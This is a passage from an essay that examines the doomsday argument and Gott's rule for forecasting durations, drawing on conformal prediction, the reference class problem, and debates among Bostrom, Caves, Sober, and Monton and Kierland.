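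Cousins knows of no general method for constructing intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate both overall and within every recognisable group of cases. He recommends looking for rules that do reasonably well in practice.

### A guarantee for the average patient

Recent work on prediction shows how much we would have to give up to get a guarantee for every individual. Suppose a doctor wants to give each new patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with a 95% chance that the range is right. A method called *split conformal prediction* can produce such ranges without assuming anything about how blood pressure depends on age, family history or symptoms, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

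The doctor fits any prediction formula to some of the earlier patients and tries it on 99 others. She sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest. Her range for the new patient is the formula's prediction plus or minus that amount. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, however bad the formula is.

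But the 95% is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, warn that the ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25. If 4% of patients are that young, the average would still be 95% if the ranges were right for 99% of everybody else. In that case, a 22-year-old patient could not rely on the predicted range, despite the 95% average.

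Earlier researchers had proved that the doctor can't instead give a useful 95% guarantee for each combination of age, family history and symptoms. If these characteristics vary continuously, any method with this guarantee has to give ranges that are infinitely long on average for almost every patient. The doctor has probably never seen a patient exactly like the new one. Unless she assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, she can't rule out that this one will respond quite differently.

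Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as ranges that are right 95% of the time for every group containing at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell within one tenth of the patients, only 5% of that tenth would get a wrong range. If prediction errors are normally distributed, these ranges would be about 43% longer than 95% ranges, and they could be many times longer if extreme outcomes sometimes occur. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports that statisticians have since found similar limits on estimating the mean or median outcome for patients with given characteristics.

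The doctor can do better if she restricts the guarantee to certain groups, such as patients who closely resemble one another. She then has to decide which resemblances count, and the more groups the guarantee covers, the wider her ranges must be.

### The narrowest class contains one case

A woman of 75 with a positive cancer test belongs to the class of people who test positive, but also to the classes of women who test positive, people in their seventies who test positive, and people who test positive on a Tuesday. Each class may have its own error rate. The *reference class problem* is the question of which rate should guide her. (A reference class here is a collection of cases, while the reference class in SSA is a collection of observers.)

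If we include every detail about her, as seems right, the class contains only her own result. Its error rate is then either 0% or 100%, and she can't tell which without knowing whether she has cancer. Pawitan and colleagues make the same point about intervals. If we count only cases with exactly the same data, the interval is either always right or never right, so a gambler has no basis for a bet.

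The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This makes sense because narrower classes are more like the case in hand but contain less data. NHS-Galleri had enough positive results to estimate, to within about two percentage points, the proportion that were correct. With only 18 positives, nine of them correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly a quarter to three quarters.

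Reichenbach's rule gives no answer when two classes conflict. Suppose 20% of positive results are wrong among people over 70 and 60% are wrong among people who take a certain drug, and nobody has measured the rate among people over 70 who take the drug. If that group is small, its error rate could be anything from 0% to 100% without changing the other two rates much. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn says the common view since Reichenbach has been that we can't draw any conclusion in such a case, but disagrees with it.

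Fisher's conditions help decide which details to include. The woman can ignore that it was a Tuesday if the error rate is the same on Tuesdays, and she can't use a detail she doesn't know. But she may know many details whose effect on the error rate nobody has measured.

One could also say that her result has a separate probability of being wrong relative to each class, rather than a single one. The different error rates would then be consistent, but she would still need to know which one to act on when deciding how worried to be.

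Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid assigning contradictory probabilities to the same interval. Neyman's is to assign no probability to any particular interval. The Bayesian way is to condition on all the data, which works if we have a prior. But a doctor who bases the prior for the woman of 75 on frequencies must again decide whose frequencies to use, as with Isaac.

### The same problem in the theory of knowledge

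*Reliabilism*, which judges beliefs by how people form them, has a very similar difficulty. In its most widely discussed form, it holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that the theory is incomplete until it specifies which process that is. PhilPapers' *the generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from vision, from vision in good conditions, and from vision in good conditions at that exact place and time. Vision in general is less reliable than vision in good conditions, and the most specific process may have produced only one belief.

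Some reliabilists want to pick out the process by common sense, and others by the categories of psychology or by the context of the conversation. In 2004, James Beebe proposed a statistical answer, roughly that we should use the broadest class of cases that we can't divide into groups with different success rates. Critics replied that we can always divide the cases into true beliefs and false ones. If the theory allows that division, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false one from a perfectly unreliable process, so reliability adds nothing to truth.

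Fisher's gambler avoids this because he can't recognise the winning throws in advance. A reliabilist can't easily use that answer, because reliabilists judge a belief by how reliable the process behind it is, whether or not the believer can tell. It would therefore be odd if the choice of process depended on what the believer can recognise.

PhilArchive describes the debate as unresolved. Michael Bishop argues that every theory of justification must solve the generality problem, but Conee disputes his argument in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013). Bishop's claim seems right for anyone who defends a rule by its track record, since a track record always covers some collection of uses.

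### What a user has to know

These examples suggest a check on any defence of a rule by its error rate, which is to ask whether the user knows something about their own case that puts it in a group with a different error rate. If so, and they know that group's rate, they should use it instead of the average. The researcher with the crude scale should use 10% if she applies Cox's more powerful test, even though the average is 5%.

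Often the user of a rule knows which group a case belongs to but not the rule's error rate for that group. The 22-year-old patient knows her age, but perhaps nobody has checked the doctor's ranges for people of that age. The average of 95% may then be the best figure available, but she has less reason to rely on it than a gambler has to rely on a one-sixth chance of throwing a six. The gambler has evidence that the chance is the same in every recognisable group of throws, because dice makers take great care to ensure this.

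A defender of a rule therefore has to do more than show that most of its users are right. Users always know something about their own case, so the defender also needs a reason to think that this knowledge makes no difference to the error rate. The theorem that Pawitan and colleagues proved gives such a reason for a single normally distributed measurement of a quantity that could have any value. Anyone who applies Gott's rule knows the present age of the thing in question, so its defenders would have to show that the rule succeeds equally often at every age.

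## Does it refute the doomsday argument that early humans would have been misled by it?

By 2000 BC about 25 billion people had been born. A farmer in Mesopotamia who knew this and assumed her place in the order of births was typical would have given an even chance that no more than 50 billion people would ever live. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a forum post with such forecasts for several periods, puts the 50-billionth birth at about 219 BC. About 118 billion people have now been born, so she would have been wrong.

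People who lived earlier would have done far worse. The ten-millionth human would have been 95% confident that at most 200 million people would ever live, which is less than 0.2% of the number born so far. The Carter–Leslie argument would have misled this person too. It would have multiplied the odds in favour of a total of 200 million over a total of 200 billion by 1,000, and we now know that the smaller total is false.

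This objection is more serious than a complaint that the argument sometimes fails, because early humans would have used the same premises and steps as somebody who uses the argument today, with the same confidence. Anyone who trusts it now seems to need to explain why it should work better for them than it would have for early humans.

### An unlucky minority

Defenders of the argument think they can answer by counting how many people would be right and how many would be misled. Bostrom's *FAQ* calls the misled people an unlucky minority and adds that following the doomsday argument maximises the fraction of people who are right. Gott makes the point in Copernican terms, arguing that a person is more likely to be in an ordinary place than a special one because there are many more ordinary places.

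Gott also calculated from worldwide life tables that his 95% rule would correctly predict the remaining lifespan of 96% of the people alive on the day he published it in 1993. It does best for the middle-aged and less well for the very young and the very old. Gott doesn't count this against the rule, because he had promised only an overall success rate.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now*, compares birth rank with latitude. Number everybody in the world by how far south they were born, starting at the South Pole. For most people, the number born further south is a reasonable guess at the number born further north, but somebody born in Antarctica would get an absurd answer. Simpson says that a method with 98% confidence should fail 2% of the time, and that people at the extremes of latitude, height or date of birth are simply the ones for whom it fails. With 50 independent rankings, a person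 will probably be extreme in one of them, and the method will succeed in the other 49. (The expected number of failures is indeed one, and the chance of at least one is about 64%.)

This is a fair account of what 98% confidence means, but it assumes the rankings are independent. One person's errors average out over 50 unrelated rankings, whereas people who live at the same time have nearly the same birth rank, so they share the same errors.

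Simpson also considers the complaint that early humans would have been wrong by a factor of thousands. By his formula, the probability that the total is more than 1,000 times one's own rank is 1 in 1,000. An error that large should therefore happen to about one person in 1,000, and it does, because only the first thousandth of people make it. His best guess at the total for somebody with rank r is 2r − 1. In a population of 1,000, the first person would guess 1, which is 999 too low, and the last would guess 1,999, which is 999 too high. The average of all the guesses would be exactly 1,000. The early errors look worse because we tend to compare errors as ratios, and the first person is wrong by a factor of 1,000 while the last is wrong by a factor of about 2.

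He also argues against people who expect a very long future. If everybody concludes that they live unusually early in human history, most of them must be wrong, because most people can't belong to a small minority. This counts against a policy of believing oneself early. But someone can reject the doomsday argument without adopting that policy, for example by holding that all we can infer about the future from our birth rank is that the total number of humans will be at least that large.

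### Is 501 against 499 a lousy record?

Korb and Oliver tried to refute the doomsday argument by counting the people it would mislead. Their "targeting truth" principle requires a good inductive method to do better than a coin toss in the actual world. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom concludes that the total is at most twice their own birth rank. The 501 people ranked 500 or higher are right and the other 499 are wrong. Korb and Oliver called this "a lousy track record" and inferred that something must be very wrong with the argument.

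Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, replied that 501 out of 1,000 is still better than a coin toss, which is true but hardly reassuring. His more important point was that Korb and Oliver had picked the boldest claim on which a believer would bet at even odds. Believers who make weaker claims are right more often:

| Claim about the total | Ranks of the people who are wrong | Number who are right |
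|---|---|---|
| At most 2 times my rank | 1 to 499 | 501 |
| At most 3 times my rank | 1 to 333 | 667 |
| At most 10 times my rank | 1 to 99 | 901 |
| At most 20 times my rank | 1 to 49 | 951 |
| At most 30 times my rank | 1 to 33 | 967 |

If each person in any large population claims that the total number of people is at most k times their own birth rank, about 1 − 1/k of them will be right.

Korb and Oliver answered in *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'* (1999) that the advantage over guessing approaches zero as the population grows. This is correct for their example, since in a population of a million, "at most twice my rank" is right for 500,001 people and wrong for 499,999. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* responds that this misses the point, because someone who bets at the worst odds she would accept can't expect to gain much.

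Bostrom has the better argument here. A weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days, and sees rain on 501 of them, has an excellent record. On whether the total is at most 30 times their rank, the believer's answer is right for 967 people in 1,000, while a coin toss would be right only about half the time. A coin toss would do about as well as the believer on whether the total is at most twice their rank.

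Korb and Oliver's other answer was about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together are certain to lose money. Philosophers use them to expose inconsistent beliefs. Korb and Oliver thought it didn't matter whether believers could protect themselves by accepting only very favourable bets, since "the point is that their principles are advising them wrongly". Bostrom, who wasn't sure he understood this, replied that the victim of a Dutch book is bound to lose, whereas the believers in the example can expect to gain.

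The arithmetic supports him. If all 1,000 people bet £1 at even odds that the total is at most twice their rank, they win £501 and lose £499. If each risks £29 to win £1 on "at most 30 times my rank", they win £967 and lose £957. Either way, the group roughly breaks even, as it should at fair odds. To show that the believers' principles misled them, Korb and Oliver would have needed an example with a guaranteed loss, and theirs doesn't have one.

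But Bostrom's larger numbers prove less than they seem to. The rule is right for 967 people rather than 501 because it makes a weaker claim. It is easy to get a high success rate that way, and somebody who chooses an interval by rolling a die has one too.

The numbers in the table also belong to a rule that uses birth rank alone, as Gott's does. *Invalid Objections* says that people who take other evidence into account, as Leslie recommends, can improve on it. This is true if their evidence is good, but they lose the guaranteed success rate. Suppose everybody in the population of 1,000 starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the total will be a million rather than 1,000. The Carter–Leslie argument divides these odds by 1,000, to 10 to 1, so all 1,000 people still favour the wrong total. The argument has moved them all towards the truth, but a count of right and wrong answers would not show this.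 The success rate that defenders quote therefore describes Gott's version, which Bostrom himself rejects.

### Other rules with the same success rate

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) tells a parable about a student who asks a teacher how many people are yet to be born. The teacher reasons that Copernicus removed us from the centre of the universe, so we shouldn't expect to be at the centre of history either. Given that 109 billion people have been born, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is outside the range of 98 to 119 billion, and says it could be countless trillions or zero.

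This rule is exactly as reliable as Gott's. Everybody who uses it claims not to be among the middle 5% of humans, so in a population of 1,000 it is right for 950 people. Gott's rule is also right for 950, since it is wrong for the first 25 and the last 25. Lacki points out that one can build such a rule around any point in history, by claiming not to be near it:

| People for whom the rule is wrong | Success rate | Births still to come, after 109 billion |
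|---|---|---|
| First 2.5% and last 2.5% (Gott's rule) | 95% | Between 2.8 billion and 4.3 trillion |
| First 5% | 95% | At most 2.1 trillion |
| Middle 5% (Noonday) | 95% | Any number not within about a tenth of 109 billion |
| Last 5% | 95% | At least 5.7 billion, with no upper limit |

The rule in the bottom row would not have misled any early humans, so someone worried only by the early-human objection could adopt it to avoid that objection. But the rule gives no warning of an early end, and it is wrong for the people who most need that warning.

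The *FAQ* is therefore wrong to say that the doomsday argument maximises the fraction of people who are right, at least for predictions of this kind. The four rules tie, and the trivial claim that the total is at least as large as one's own rank beats them all, because it is right for everybody. Gott's point about special places doesn't break the tie, because a person is equally unlikely to be in any particular stretch that contains 5% of humanity, whether at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. If anything, as Lacki remarks, the Copernican principle should make us doubt that we are in the middle.

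One can break the tie by asking how often each rule excludes *wrong* totals, which was Neyman's second requirement for an interval. Suppose the true total is 1,000, and consider the false total of 10,000. If everyone says "at most 20 times my rank", the 501 people ranked 500 or higher would allow this total, and the other 499 would rule it out. If everyone uses the Noonday rule, all 1,000 would allow it, because only someone with a rank near 5,000 could rule it out. Against totals that are too small, the two rules do about equally well.

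So there is a reason to prefer the doomsday rule to the Noonday rule, but it isn't the success rate. That reason also depends on judging a rule by its performance over all birth ranks, weighted equally. This is the obvious way to judge a rule when somebody draws numbered balls from an urn, but it needs more of a defence when nobody made a draw.

Lacki explains that the Noonday trick doesn't work on the Carter–Leslie argument, which gives a probability for every possible total and not just a range. Suppose the prior probability that N people will ever live is proportional to 1/N. After one updates on one's birth rank, the probability that the total is more than 100 times that rank is about 1%. A Bayesian could announce a 95% range that leaves out totals close to twice their own rank and includes the enormous ones, but this would hide how improbable the enormous ones are. They are improbable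 largely because of SSA, which Lacki thinks shouldn't be applied here. Whether or not he is right, the Carter–Leslie argument depends on SSA, and counting how many people would be right can't replace it.

### The people who are wrong come first

A clinic's false alarms are spread over the year and among many kinds of patients. But if every human concluded that the total number of humans will be at most 20 times their own birth rank, the errors would all fall on the first 5% of humans. There have been 118 billion births so far, so anyone among the first 5.9 billion people who drew this conclusion was wrong.

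At today's rate of about 132 million births a year, the total number of people ever born will reach 2.36 trillion, 20 times the current 118 billion, in about 17,000 years. If humanity lasts longer than that, everybody born up to now will have been wrong, and the 95% who are right will all be people born after us.

It can be reasonable to follow a rule whose failures all fall on the earliest people, even though it may seem perverse to take comfort from the success of people who don't exist yet and may never exist. In a thought experiment of Leslie's, somebody plans to rear three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. A woman in the experiment knows the plan, but not which century she is in or which sex came first. If everybody bets that the larger batch has their own sex, the 5,000 people in the later batch win and the three in the early batch lose.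 The bet was still sensible for those three, because nothing they knew distinguished them from the 5,000.

Bostrom uses this case against a different objection, but it is also the best answer to the objection about early humans. This answer depends on what the three people know, because if one of them learned that she was in the first batch, she should bet the other way.

Early humans didn't know that they were early relative to the total number of humans who would ever live. The doomsday argument gives the wrong answer for everyone in the first 5% of all humans, but nobody can tell whether they belong to that group without knowing the total. Similarly, Fisher's gambler can't tell in advance which throws will land on an odd number. The ten-millionth human might have known her rank exactly. If the species had died out after 12 million people, she would have been one of its later members, and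 her claim that the total was at most 200 million would have been right.

Early humans would also not have been foolish to expect an early end. The forum post lists ten other species of *Homo*, all now extinct. It also argues that a forecast of another 1,800 years would not have seemed strange to the Mesopotamian farmer, since war had recently destroyed the Third Dynasty of Ur and her gods were thought to anger easily. This is weak evidence for the method, though. The same calculation for AD 1200 gives an even chance of the end coming by AD 4220, and the post concedes that many medieval Christians expected it much sooner.

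Early humans differ from the very young people in Gott's lifespan example. Anybody can see that a baby is near the start of her life, because we know roughly how long people live, but nobody has comparable figures for civilisations. People do know their own birth rank and the age of their species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this knowledge is enough for Gott's rule to lose its success rate, but that is a separate objection and is not specific to early humans.

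The argument's past failures don't show that it will fail for our generation. Take the claim that the total number of humans will be at most twice one's own birth rank. It has turned out wrong for the first 59 billion people, roughly everybody born before AD 180, and remains undecided for the other 59 billion. Nobody has been right yet because the claim can come true only when the last human has been born. In AD 180, after 58 billion births, it was also wrong for half of the people and undecided for the other half. The split will be the same in every future century, whether the end is near or far away, so it can't help us tell which.

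The mistakes of early humans don't refute the doomsday argument, and they aren't evidence against the claim that 90% of humans come after the first tenth. But that claim would be true of any finite history, so we can't use it to work out which history we are in. Pointing out that the misled people were a minority answers the objection, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to expect humanity to end early.

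## Does Gott's rule keep its error rate once the age is known?

Gott's reasoning at the Berlin Wall would have been just as good for a visitor who didn't know the Wall's age, but that visitor couldn't have used it to make a forecast in years. Gott could because he knew the Wall was eight years old, and knowing the age may change the odds that the rule gives a wrong answer.

### A guarantee for people who don't know the age

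Gelman and Robert regard the doomsday argument as a disguised confidence interval. They explain its guarantee by imagining that we pick one person at random from each of thousands of past populations. In 95% of the populations, that person's birth rank would be between 2.5% and 97.5% of the final total, so an interval calculated from the rank would contain the total 95% of the time. They call the doomsday argument "the ultimate triumph" of an idea popular with teachers of Bayesian statistics, that students always mistake such a figure for the chance that one particular interval is right.

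Their diagnosis fits Gott's rule better than it fits the Carter–Leslie argument, which starts from prior probabilities. They dismiss the Bayesian versions as failed attempts to turn an average into a statement about one case, but leave the detailed criticism to others.

The physicist Carlton Caves worked out what happens to the average when we learn the age. He pictures a graph with one point for each thing now in progress, showing its age on the horizontal axis and its remaining life on the vertical axis. Things that last 10 years all lie on one diagonal line, from age 0 with 10 years left to age 10 with none left. Things that last 50 years lie on a longer diagonal further out. If we look at a random moment, the points are spread evenly along each diagonal, so half of the things are past their midpoint, however long they last. This is why Gott's rule seems to need no information about lifetimes.

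Somebody who knows the age is looking at a vertical line on this graph, which crosses many diagonals. How many points lie at each crossing depends on how common the different lifetimes are. Let Q(t) be the proportion of such things that last at least t years. The chance that something of age t will reach twice its age is then

Q(2t) / Q(t)

Gott's rule gives a person a probability of one half of living to twice their current age, whatever that age is. For people in rich countries, the actual probability is over 90% at age 30 and practically zero at age 65. Learning a person's age rules out shorter lifetimes and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Caves concludes that the Copernican principle has no bearing on the forecast once we know the age.

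One of Caves's examples is a timer that always runs for 30 minutes. If we find it ticking but can't see the display, we can reasonably say there is an even chance that it is past halfway. If the display shows that 20 minutes have passed, exactly 10 are left, but Gott's rule still gives a one-third chance that it will stop before then. Another example is an atom in an excited state that lasts 20 minutes on average. The chance that it will stay excited for another hour is about 5%, however long it has been excited. For an atom that has been excited for 15 minutes, Gott's rule gives 20%.

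### Ten years or a thousand

Suppose that two processes start every year, one that will last 10 years and one that will last 1,000. Once this has gone on for long enough, there are always 10 short processes and 1,000 long ones in progress. For each of them, somebody predicts that it will end before doubling its present age:

| Present age | Short processes | Long processes | Correct predictions |
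|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 5 | 5 | 0 out of 10 |
| 5 to 10 years | 5 | 5 | 5 out of 10 |
| 10 to 500 years | 0 | 490 | 0 out of 490 |
| 500 to 1,000 years | 0 | 500 | 500 out of 500 |
| All ages | 10 | 1,000 | 505 out of 1,010 |

Across all ages, the prediction is right exactly half the time, as it should be under Gott's rule. But at age 3 it is never right, because even a short process will reach age 10. At age 7 it is right half the time, because short and long processes are equally common at that age and only the short ones will end before age 14. Between 10 and 500 years it is never right, and from 500 years on it is always right.

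The 95% version has the same problem. It predicts that a process aged 15 years will last between about five months and 585 years more, but any process of that age must be a long one with 985 years left. The range is wrong for every process aged between 10 and 25 years and right for every process aged between 25 and 975, even though the rule is right 95% of the time overall.

Age is still informative in this example. A process aged 3 years has 502 years left on average, because it may be one of the short ones, while a process aged 11 has 989. So the older process has the longer expected future, as Gott would say, although his 50% figure is wrong for both.

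### Forty-four shows in New York

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on 27 May 1993, the day his paper came out, after calling each theatre to ask when its show had opened. In November 1997 he reported that 36 had closed, all within their 95% ranges. *How to Predict Everything* (Ferris, 1999), a *New Yorker* article describing the method, gave the same number. Gott put it at 40 in 2007. An article quoted in *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, put it at 42 as of 2016, with two shows still open. None had closed outside its range. If the 44 forecasts were independent, the chance of no failures would be about 10%, so Gott was slightly lucky.

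A finer count gives a similar result. A journal referee told the philosopher Elliott Sober that 38 of the shows had closed by the start of 2002. A footnote in Sober's *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* lists how far through its run each of them was on Gott's date. Twenty were in the first half and 18 in the second.

Gott also tried the rule on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the same day. By 2003 it had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.6%, if we assume that nobody stays in office past the age of 100.

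These are good results, but they support only the average claim. The processes that last 10 or 1,000 years would pass the same test. If Gott had made forecasts for all 1,010 of them from their known ages, 95% would have come true, even though the forecast for a 15-year-old process is certain to fail. To check the claim at a known age, he would need to take many shows that had all been running for about a week and see whether half of them closed within another week. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and closed 10 days later, and *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and closed after another 2,663, but we can't infer what usually happens at either age from one show.

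Gott cites a study of 2,256 political leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would last. This is some evidence for basing predictions on a leader's time in power, but it doesn't confirm Gott's percentages.

### Wide ranges are easy to get right

The upper limit of Gott's 95% range is always 1,521 times the lower limit. The range for the musical *Cats* was 100 days to 415 years. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it between about 3 and 4,800 more years. Caves remarks that anyone could have written down a range like that without any analysis. Sober compares tests of such wide ranges to checking that a coin is fair by seeing whether 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. A fair coin will pass, but so will most unfair ones.

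In *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, Glanz (2000) recalls asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would next win it. Gott was 95% confident that they would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005, and Gott counted this as a success. Caves calculated that the rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by then. Giving each of the 30 major-league teams an equal chance every year would have put that chance at 26%.

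Caves therefore recommends checking how much probability the rule gives to very long futures. By November 1999 *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68 years. It closed 285 days later. This is only one show, but Sober's examples suggest a wider problem. If the rule holds for repressive regimes that are 50 years old, one in 40 of them should last at least another 1,950 years. Sober would bet that the true proportion is far smaller, and that seems right.

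### Six old dogs

Caves wanted to bet on things whose ages were known and see the results in his lifetime, so he asked the people in his physics department about their dogs. In December 1999 he had a notarized list of 24 dogs. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to pay Gott $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its current age, if Gott would pay him $1,000 when it didn't.

By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of doubling its age, so each bet was worth $500 to Gott on average, or $3,000 for all six. (Caves first gave this figure as $6,000 and corrected it in 2008.) If the dogs' fates were independent, Gott's chance of losing money overall was 7 in 64, or about 11%. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) gives Gott's answer as "I don't do bets." By the middle of 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had doubled its age.

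Gott thought Caves had chosen the dogs unfairly. In his view, his own rule should work for a random dog on the list, or for all 24 together, but not for only the oldest or the youngest, because they are "special by definition". He expected at least 22 of his 24 forecasts at the 95% level to come true, since only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any chance of living for more than another 39 times their current age.

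Gott was probably right about the 24 dogs, and Caves agrees that the rule works for dogs chosen without regard to age. But Gott's published forecasts, such as those for the Wall and for *Nature*, are about individual things whose ages he knew. Caves objects that Gott makes forecasts at particular ages and then defends them with the average over all ages. Gott also says that the rule should work for "your dog", but an owner who knows her dog is 14 would be foolish to give it an even chance of reaching 28.

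A better defence of Gott's rule than its average error rate is that we have no record of how long species like ours last. By contrast, we know that a 14-year-old dog is old, but only because people have seen so many dogs die.

### Two geysers

The philosophers Monton and Kierland develop this defence in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They think it uncharitable to read the rule as applying no matter what else we know. A teacher who knows when a class ends shouldn't use the rule to predict how long it will go on, and Gott himself had said that actual data on lifetimes take priority. He recommends the rule when we have nothing better.

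Monton and Kierland illustrate such a case with a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. One sign says that a geyser has been erupting for 10 minutes, and another says that a second geyser has been erupting for 10 years. It seems natural to expect the second geyser to continue for longer. The visitor would not be very surprised to see the 10-minute eruption stop, but would be astonished to see the 10-year eruption end.

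How the visitor came to see the geyser matters too. If a tour bus brings people to watch a geyser start, they can't use the few minutes it has been erupting to predict how long it will last, since they would have seen those minutes in any case. Gott rules out forecasts at weddings for this reason. But Monton and Kierland point out that a stranger who came across a couple by chance one minute after their vows shouldn't use the rule either. The rule would imply an even chance of the marriage ending within the next minute, and we know enough about marriages to reject that.

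### Deriving the rule from a prior

We can give something of known age a 50% chance of reaching twice that age only if we started with suitable prior probabilities for its lifetime. Gott and his defenders use a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime. This prior gives lifetimes between 1 and 10 minutes the same probability as lifetimes between 10 and 100 minutes, or between 1 and 10 centuries.

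Suppose we come across something with lifetime T at a random moment in its life. Every age up to T is then equally likely, so the likelihood of finding it at age t is proportional to 1/T if T is greater than t, and zero otherwise. Multiplying this by the 1/T prior gives a posterior proportional to 1/T² for T greater than t. The probability that the lifetime exceeds k times the present age is therefore exactly 1/k. For k = 2 this is one half, and for k = 40 it is 2.5%, which gives the upper limit of Gott's 95% range.

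Gott's forecasts are therefore right equally often at every age if lifetimes follow this prior. They also stay consistent as time passes. A geyser that has been erupting for 10 minutes has a one-half chance of reaching 20 minutes and a one-quarter chance of reaching 40. If it reaches 20, its chance of reaching 40 becomes one half, which is also what the rule gives when we apply it again at 20 minutes.

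The statistician Harold Jeffreys had used the same prior for a traveller who sees a tram numbered 100 in an unfamiliar town. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, the prior gives an even chance that there are at least 200. Monton and Kierland think the best argument for this prior came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose the visitor to the park misread a sign, and a geyser has been erupting for 10 years, not 10 minutes. Somebody who knew nothing about how long geysers last should make the same forecast with "years" in place of "minutes". Jaynes proved that only the 1/T prior has this property.

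The probabilities in this prior don't add up to one, because there are infinitely many possible lifetimes and the prior doesn't fall off fast enough. Monton and Kierland accept this because the posterior probabilities do add up to one, though they acknowledge that others object. Still, no actual collection of things can follow a prior like this exactly. Suppose that the lifetimes of things now in progress follow it up to a maximum of 1,000 years. The chance of doubling one's age is then almost exactly 50% at age 1, 44% at age 100, 17% at age 400, and zero from age 500 on. The rule works well only at ages far from any limit.

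### Things that start and things we come across

Caves thinks this derivation contains a mistake. Half of the processes that start in the earlier example are short, but 99% of those in progress are long, because a long process is in progress for 100 times as many years. Suppose a visitor finds a process aged 7 and forgets that most processes in progress are long. She starts with even odds, multiplies them by likelihoods of 1/10 for a short process and 1/1,000 for a long one, and concludes that the process is 100 times as likely to be short as long, when the odds at age 7 are actually even.

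To correct the mistake, she must multiply her prior by T before she uses the age. This factor cancels the likelihood of 1/T, much as SIA cancels the effect of SSA in the doomsday argument. Gott's rule then follows only if, among all the things that ever *start*, the probability of a lifetime T is proportional to 1/T².

Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's prior can describe the things that are in progress now, and so already includes the factor of T. Mathematically the two sides agree, since 1/T² multiplied by T is 1/T, and Caves mentions this himself. They disagree about whether the 1/T prior, as an expression of ignorance, should describe everything that ever starts or only the things in progress now. If it describes everything that ever starts, with durations up to a billion times the present age, the corrected chance that something will double its age is about 97%, not 50%. Monton and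 Kierland find it reasonable to apply the prior to things in progress, but they admit that rationality doesn't require it.

In *Against the Copernicans*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) found another difficulty. Suppose play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. By Gott's rule, A has a 91% chance of still running in 10 weeks' time and B has a 50% chance. The state of affairs in which both plays are running began when B opened, so it is also 10 weeks old, and the rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 10 weeks. But if both plays are as likely to be running then as B is, A is certain to be running if B is, which nothing about the two plays could justify.

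Commenters on Weatherson's post replied that the rule applies to each play but not to the combination. If the plays are independent, the chance that both will still be running is about 45%. This is a fair reply, but it means we can't use the rule for everything whose age we know. We first have to decide which durations the 1/T prior describes, and we can't tell that from the ages alone.

### Sober's demand for evidence

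Sober argues that how a thing's age relates to its future is an empirical question, not something we can know in advance, and that the answer varies. An adult animal usually has less time left the older it is. Leigh Van Valen found evidence in 1973 that, within various groups of organisms, a genus or family is equally likely to die out whatever its age. Broadway shows may have more time left the longer they have already run. Gott wants us to assume a positive relationship until we have evidence against it, whereas Sober expects that most biologists would say "in the absence of data, you should go out and get some".

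Monton and Kierland answer that data are sometimes unavailable, and that using the rule until data arrive does no harm. They also think Sober's position is hard to follow in practice. If he makes no forecasts about unfamiliar geysers, he should be no more surprised to see an eruption end after millions of years than after a few seconds. Sober could say that, for all the visitor knows, most geysers in the park started at the same time and are due to stop now. Monton and Kierland accept that this is possible but find it much less likely than the alternatives. They don't share Sober's agnosticism, but they don't accuse him of irrationality.

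The geyser example makes it hard to believe that age is never informative when we know nothing else, but it supports only the direction of Gott's forecasts. Someone may be sure that the 10-year geyser will outlast the 10-minute one without thinking that each has a 50% chance of doubling its age. The visitor's surprise may also come from ordinary experience. Monton and Kierland allow that part of the intuition could come from looking for the best explanation, since whatever has kept something going for a long time is likely to be durable. Sober could accept that inference because it relies on what we have learned about causes.

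### Do we know the time scale for humanity?

Caves's view is close to that of Monton and Kierland, who defend Gott against him. He considers the rule "your best bet" when we can't identify something's time scale, but thinks we usually can. Institutions such as *Nature*, for example, have to survive the replacement of each generation of staff and readers. If an established journal has a constant risk of closing and lasts another 60 years on average, *Nature* had a 13% chance in 1993 of surviving another 123 years, while Gott's rule gives 50%. Monton and Kierland concede that we often, and perhaps always, know more than the age. In those cases they recommend a different prior, which may still give older things longer expected futures.

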